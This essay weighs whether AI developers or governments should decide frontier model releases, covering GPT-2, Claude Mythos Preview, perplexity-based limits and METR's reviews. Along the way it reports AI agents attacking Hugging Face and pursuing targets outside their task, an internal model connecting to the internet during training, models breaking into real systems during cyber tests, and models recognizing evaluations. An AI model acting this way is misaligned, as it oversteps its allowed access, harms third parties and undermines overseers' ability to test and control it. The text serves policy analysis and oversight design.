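Even a complete dataset would contain no case in which everyone died, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets invent ten technologies that they fear will wipe them out. If each technology has a 10 percent chance of doing so, about 350 planets survive all ten. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, about 990 survive. Historians on every surviving planet find that none of the ten fears came true, whether their planet was lucky or never in much danger. A historian might argue that her survival is evidence of low risks, since low risks would have made it more likely, but philosophers disagree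 about whether that reasoning is sound.

This greatly weakens the claim that predictions of apocalypse deserve no attention because they have always failed. It affects the rest of the record much less, because societies survive and document disasters that kill thousands or millions of people. History can therefore still inform fears about hacking, fraud or lost jobs. Technologies capable of killing everyone would probably also cause many smaller catastrophes and narrow escapes, which survivors would notice. A shortage of these is some evidence of safety, but not evidence against a danger that strikes all at once.

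Survivors can also examine why a particular fear did not come true, as Drexler did with grey goo, without knowing how many planets there are where everyone died. The extinctions missing from the record only remove one reason for believing that AI is safe, and are not evidence that it is dangerous.

### AI as normal technology

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at how quickly earlier technologies spread rather than how often people feared them. They called AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. The large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how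 people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does disastrous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. They also expect organizations to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down long before anyone trusted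 it with important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, as they note in *At a glance*. Their objection applies to the invented 5 percent above as much as to Hubinger's 10 percent. The calculation can show how an alarm should change an estimate, but it can't supply the starting estimate.

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimpressive. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published that November, put more weight on AI's power. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. They disagree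 equally with AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome these limits and with people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. They favor many defenses against AI's risks and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

Their treatment of self-improving AI has changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to look beyond the gradual future they described. Kapoor and colleagues now take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress toward it to give society early warning. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is necessary because such results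 can be out of date within months.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but readers' wish for comfort doesn't prove the essay wrong, just as a company's wish for sales doesn't prove its claims wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face was a more direct test. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI's risks to come mainly from its deployment, so that slow adoption would limit them. But the OpenAI models could do harm before any customer adopted them. The way the attack came to light fits the theory better, because Hugging Face raised the alarm itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the main defenses should lie outside the model, for instance in the cybersecurity of possible targets. Electricity is a useful precedent for harms that grow as more people use AI, such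 as job losses, but much less useful for harms that a model can do while its developer is still testing it.

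## The case for leaving release to the developers

A developer that is still testing a model knows more about it than anyone outside the company. Its engineers can query the version without safety filters, read the training records and see which tests the model failed. An outside panel would need time to learn as much and would depend on the developer for most of the information. People who want to leave release decisions to developers argue first from this knowledge. They also argue that developers can act faster than governments, can release a model in stages and withdraw it, and lose money and reputation if they decide badly.

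Developers can act much faster than political institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. In June 2026 Anthropic moved to shut down two of its models on the day the government's order arrived. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models in March 2026, but it takes effect only in January 2027. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that the law requires disclosure but gives nobody the power to halt a release.

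Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives another reason to start with voluntary action. A law also binds people who doubt the danger, and they may be right. Laws can destroy economic value, and rules for fast-changing technologies often backfire. A company that needlessly holds back its own model loses sales, but it can reverse the decision the next day.

Developers can also be sued. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He didn't think liability was enough by itself, and the limit on what a company can lose supports his view. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public that month, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI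 and Anthropic propose slowing AI development"). The threat of a billion-dollar judgment gives such a company good reason to be careful. But it can't lose more than it has, so a ten-trillion-dollar disaster would cost it no more than a two-trillion-dollar one, and after the kind of harm Jonas feared, there would be no court left to award damages.

Reputation can influence a company before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this but worries that some applicants cite a practice only to fit in. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds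 up the whole field.

### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that gradual release is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI and adapt to it while the stakes are still fairly low. If a company improved its models in secret for years and released only the last one, the public would have no experience with the weaker ones.

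There is some evidence for this. When OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, its staff worried a great deal about political disinformation. In a 2022 post, they reported that the misuse they actually caught ranged from spam for dubious medical products to role-play of racist fantasies. Internal testing had not prepared them well for what customers would do.

Developers can also reverse some mistakes within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. But by OpenAI's account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, and the company went ahead because users in trials liked it. OpenAI had better information than any outsider but still gave too much weight to the favorable trial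 results.

Learning from release, like waiting for a panic to pass, is little help with a harm that could be disastrous the first time it happens. It also depends on each model being only somewhat more capable than the last, because otherwise experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on about 8 million web pages, and could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It then released larger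 versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the research paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave larger versions to selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI used what it learned at each stage to decide on the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase from the August version to the full model made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detection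 program caught only about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But by November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model. They released it in August and said it took about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding GPT-2 had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

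GPT-2's builders were comparing it with earlier models, though people now often cite it as an example of hype. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accuses AI companies of repeating the same frightening claims since 2019. GPT-2 does look weak today. It scored 32.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent, according to Understanding AI. But OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls it arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs.

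Outsiders can judge the restriction on GPT-2 in hindsight because OpenAI eventually published the weights. No disaster followed, so the alarm about this particular model looks false. The decision to delay is easier to defend, because the delay lasted nine months, few people lost anything they needed, and OpenAI ended it after finding little harm. But the episode left people who remember it with a lasting reason to discount later warnings.

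### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more specific evidence in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had produced two. A jump that large weakens the case for learning from gradual release, because people could have learned little about the new model's danger from using the older one.

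Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, through a program called Project Glasswing. It committed $100 million to help them secure their systems. The program was meant to let the companies whose software runs much of the world's infrastructure repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Outsiders could not check most of this at the time. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that the public saw only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's findings and agreed with the model's severity ratings for 89 percent of them. It did not report how often the model flagged sound code as flawed, which similar models often do. If most findings were false, a skilled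 person would have to sort through them, making the model less useful to an attacker. The security company Aisle also reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found the claims partly justified. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That fits Aisle's result. It also suggests roughly how much time the limited release could give defenders. If other developers were on the trend line, attackers could get a model equally good at exploiting flaws in about seven months, and one equally good at finding them probably much sooner.

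Within weeks of the limited release, reports also emerged that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models. A developer can close these users' accounts once it finds them, but restricting access to approved users depends on the security of the systems that enforce the restriction.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so people could use most of Fable 5's abilities without getting its full help with dangerous tasks. The government issued its shutdown order three days later. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

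The Mythos decision is better evidence for trusting developers than the GPT-2 decision is. Anthropic found a capability that Epoch AI largely confirmed, gave defenders a head start, accepted a commercial cost and then released a similar model with restrictions. Nobody has published a count of the attacks this prevented, so the benefit is still uncertain.

### The objection from Schneier and Lie

Schneier and Lie credit Anthropic with trying to act responsibly, but object that a democratic society should not allow a for-profit company to make such a choice. By choosing the 50 organizations, Anthropic decided which infrastructure would be defended first. If it overlooked software in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

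Schneier and Lie also had a practical reason to doubt the choice. Language models work best on software like that in their training data, such as major browsers and widely used open-source programs. The companies that make these programs were well represented among those with access. Mythos Preview would probably be less effective against medical devices, industrial controls or the software of regional banks, but an attacker who knew those systems well could supply the missing expertise. Anthropic's engineers lacked the knowledge to check for this. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted Anthropic to give access to more specialists, such as control-systems engineers and people who work on medical device security.

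Supporters of Anthropic's decision can reply that no public body was ready to make it. In April 2026 no American regulator had a clear duty to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. California's law required developers to disclose capabilities but did not let officials stop a release. The European Union's AI Act required companies to reduce serious risks, but officials could not enforce that requirement until August, and, as Just Security points out, the law did not define how much reduction was enough. Waiting for a legitimate public decision would have meant either withholding the model even from defenders or releasing it to everyone and leaving governments to deal with the results.

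This is a good defense of what Anthropic did in April, but a poor argument for leaving the arrangement as it is. Just Security notes that the Trump administration had discouraged Congress from overseeing frontier AI and tried to block state laws, so the lack of a public decision-maker was partly a political choice. The next developer to build such a model might choose differently from Anthropic. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint but concluded in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that without government oversight the public is "entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs".

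Some of Schneier and Lie's proposals would leave the release decision with the developer. They asked companies to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms, and to fund access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic could have published an error rate without making the model more dangerous, and outsiders could then have judged its decision on better evidence.

### The cost of holding back alone

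Even a careful developer may release a model too early because it expects a rival to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table ranks the outcomes for developer A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

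| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3: both keep their customers and gain time for safety work | 1: A loses customers, and the danger arrives anyway |
| **A releases** | 4: A takes customers from B | 2: neither gains customers, and the danger arrives |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A is better off releasing in both cases, and so is B, so both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

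Developers did not always behave this way in 2026. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back on its own, and OpenAI soon announced it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public either. But Anthropic was able to wait partly because it was several months ahead, and a developer level with its rivals would have fallen behind.

In September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models on its own initiative. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that a fault in the network filters had let an internal model connect to the internet during training. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

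### Amodei's call to slow down

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control them. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him because OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

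Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the latest models, and he believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thought *e* in the earlier formula, the share of the harm that delay averts, had risen from almost nothing to a large figure.

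Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps to slow AI development. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

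An agreement among competitors to slow development may be illegal. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. To a customer, a joint promise to hold back better products looks much like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Developers therefore need the government's help even for a voluntary agreement.

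President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei himself thinks that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at 6 to 7 months but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese labs could not learn from American models. If American companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. On that estimate, delaying a release shrinks the lead less than slowing research does, although the difference would be smaller if model weights or secrets were stolen.

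In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but doubts that sincerity is enough. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators, but Karpf points out that they are there only because the government requires it.

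By November Amodei, the head of a leading developer, had accepted much of this. In an essay on the 30th, he proposed a federal law under which a regulator could block the release of a model it judged too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He rejected the strong version of the case for leaving release to developers, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

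He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the delay. But it accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

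### Altman and Brockman's limit, and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Infobae notes that the proposal sets no figure or deadline, names no referee and gives the government no role.

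Their suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Testers give it text it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The usual score, called log-perplexity or loss, is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

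where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is one of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A recent model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

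Small improvements in the score have therefore come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He bases a limit on perplexity because a test of known dangers can't detect an ability nobody has thought to test for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that the score covers only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores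 from an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already listed this weakness and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so the table is evidence only against a limit based on perplexity alone.

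Kaplan also argued that developers could manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. The three still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

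Kaplan also worried that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are flawed, a model can learn to chase a high score, as the boat-racing program did. Models with more first-stage training also did better on Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where a lower score is better. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Those results are hard to interpret because more capable models are also better at recognizing a test.

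He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside each company, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Using several measures would make it harder for a developer to satisfy the rules while building something dangerous, but it would also leave more room to argue about whether the developer had crossed a threshold. Amodei would have a regulator set the thresholds, while Altman and Brockman have not said who would settle such a dispute.

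## The case for governments and independent evaluators

People who want governments to control releases think that whoever decides whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold shouldn't profit from the answer. Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw the agency's recommendation on AI ethics, made this point in her reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown. She asked who would select the outside evaluators he wanted inside each company, and whether a body controlled by the industry should make decisions that affect all of humanity. She said that governments, rather than companies, have "the duty of care", and argued that people would have less reason to suspect the companies of trying to head off regulation if a government called for the slowdown.

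Even a well-meaning company has a financial reason to accept too much risk. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can release a model that would bring $10 billion in benefits, half of which the company would keep as profit, but the release has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the benefit, so society would be worse off on average. But the company's owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion against a profit of $5 billion, and they still have a financial reason to release the model.

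An October 2026 article in Common Dreams traces this gap to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants that privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. No fund can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, so the article concludes that approval has to come first. It adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, which gives the company a strong reason not to pause.

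The case for requiring approval before release is much weaker for harms that courts can put right. If a chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice, she can sue, so no regulator needs to approve the chatbot beforehand. The case applies only to models that could do more damage than their developers could pay for.

A binding rule could also help developers that want to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, A could wait without losing customers to B if a regulator were able to stop both.

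### How an approval process would work

The Common Dreams article asked Congress to make a federal license a condition of any frontier developer's public share offering. The license would require independent evaluation before deployment, a power to halt training or deployment that no computing contract could override, and insurance scaled to the plausible harm. Anthropic sold its shares in November without any such law, but the article would also license the frontier work of companies that were already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Amodei's proposal of November 30 likewise includes a regulator that could block a release. Neither idea amounts to a full procedure, but one could work like this:

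1. The developer registers the model before deployment, as August (2026) proposes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*. Registering when training begins would give the regulator more time to prepare.
2. When the developer wants to release the model, it submits its test results, including the bad ones, a description of its safeguards, and a plan that states who will get access and in what form.
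3. The regulator assigns an independent evaluator, who tests the model with and without its safety filters and checks the developer's evidence against internal records.
4. The regulator compares the findings with a published standard.
5. It then approves the release, approves a more limited one, or refuses and gives written reasons.
6. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a court, but the model stays unreleased in the meantime.
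7. After a release, the developer reports incidents by a legal deadline, and the regulator can suspend the model.

In April 2026 this procedure would probably have led to the same limited release of Mythos Preview that Anthropic chose. But a public body would have decided which hospitals, power companies and software makers got the model first, which would have answered Schneier and Lie's main objection.

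Writing the standard would be the hardest part. For hacking, a regulator could count the working attacks a model produces, as Anthropic did with Firefox. Loss of control is much harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for finding out whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra works for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but was giving her own views. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence.

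When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. The regulator will usually block a model if the developer has to show that it is safe, and usually allow it if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic faced this dispute when a bill it had drafted for Congress leaked. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's reply, which pointed out that in June, when few others did, he had publicly urged giving the government power to block releases. By Zvi's account, Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

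August, who audits AI systems for a living, proposes measures that stop short of licensing. She wants registration, a legal deadline for reporting incidents, and independent audits of test environments as well as released products. At one university, she found that a chatbot meant for general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it. Regulators would learn much more about how models fail under her proposals, but no one would gain the power to refuse a release. The audits would also address a weakness in licensing, because approval at release comes too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. August says teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out.

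### What officials could do in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission will usually act on a model that people already use or, if its weights are open, have already copied.

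The United States has fewer formal powers but in 2026 interfered more directly. After the June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* cites press reports that Altman told employees the company would comply by offering a limited preview to a small group of business customers. The administration would reportedly approve those customers case by case. This arrangement resembled a licensing system without a published standard.

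In September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI) agreed to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which leaves the companies to regulate themselves. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

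The commitment creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. An auditor who found a company's controls failing would report to that company's board, which could still launch the model. Congress seems unlikely to pass binding rules soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the solutions in an earlier congressional report had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

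| Measure | What officials can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, restrict access to the market, fine developers | Yes, within the EU, but usually after the launch |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Suspend foreign nationals' access | Yes; Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| US request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 | Approve customers case by case | Only if the developer agrees |
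| US executive order of June 2 | Examine a model up to 30 days early | No; the scheme is voluntary |
| California and New York laws | Require disclosure (in New York from January 2027) | No |
| White House commitment | Nothing new | No |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own models. The August 2026 report covers the period up to July 15. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by claiming, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from the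 kinds of misalignment it knows about. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's response in October is a useful test of what outsiders can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. They could not check the company's claims against its records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

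The three reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

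If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, the rating may not apply to the next, stronger model. The review also shows how much a licensing decision would depend on the burden of proof. A regulator could have approved these models if it asked only for an expert's best guess, but would have had to refuse if it required the developer to demonstrate safety.

METR had much better access for its next review. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, though customer data and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

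In November METR looked at the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It also reported that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't properly check that figure, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Greater access gave METR a better view, but the public still had to trust its judgment.

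Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find things it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. METR didn't find the fourth case itself, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outside group.

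Government testers can also cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and its internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. A regulator that tested every frontier model would need containment at least as good as the developers'.

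### Slow or captured regulators

Ramos accepts that assessing a frontier model within 30 days would take "massive public sector expertise", which governments would first have to pay for. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The October review came out more than three months after the date it covered. At that pace, a regulator would often rule on models that their developers had already replaced.

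Evaluators could avoid some of this delay by starting during training and using larger teams to work on several questions at once. The law would also have to specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval would let a government abolish the system by not hiring anyone, while automatic refusal would mean that a staff shortage blocked releases. A short extension that the regulator has to justify in public would limit both problems.

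Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* instead favors regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, as governments did with railway rates and worker safety. Like Grady and Castro's advice to lawmakers, this approach suits harms that officials can observe and then reduce, such as monopoly or lost jobs, but not a sudden catastrophe.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, especially if it depends on them for staff and information. Ramos sees this danger in a public-private partnership that Demis Hassabis and his team have been developing to set safety standards. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on broader questions about advanced AI and its governance. Such a body could probably hire experts more easily than a government agency, but Ramos thinks it would give AI companies too much influence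 over how it is run, financed and organized. Charging developers a compulsory fee but giving them no seats on the board would keep their funding and reduce their influence.

### Evaluators chosen by the companies they evaluate

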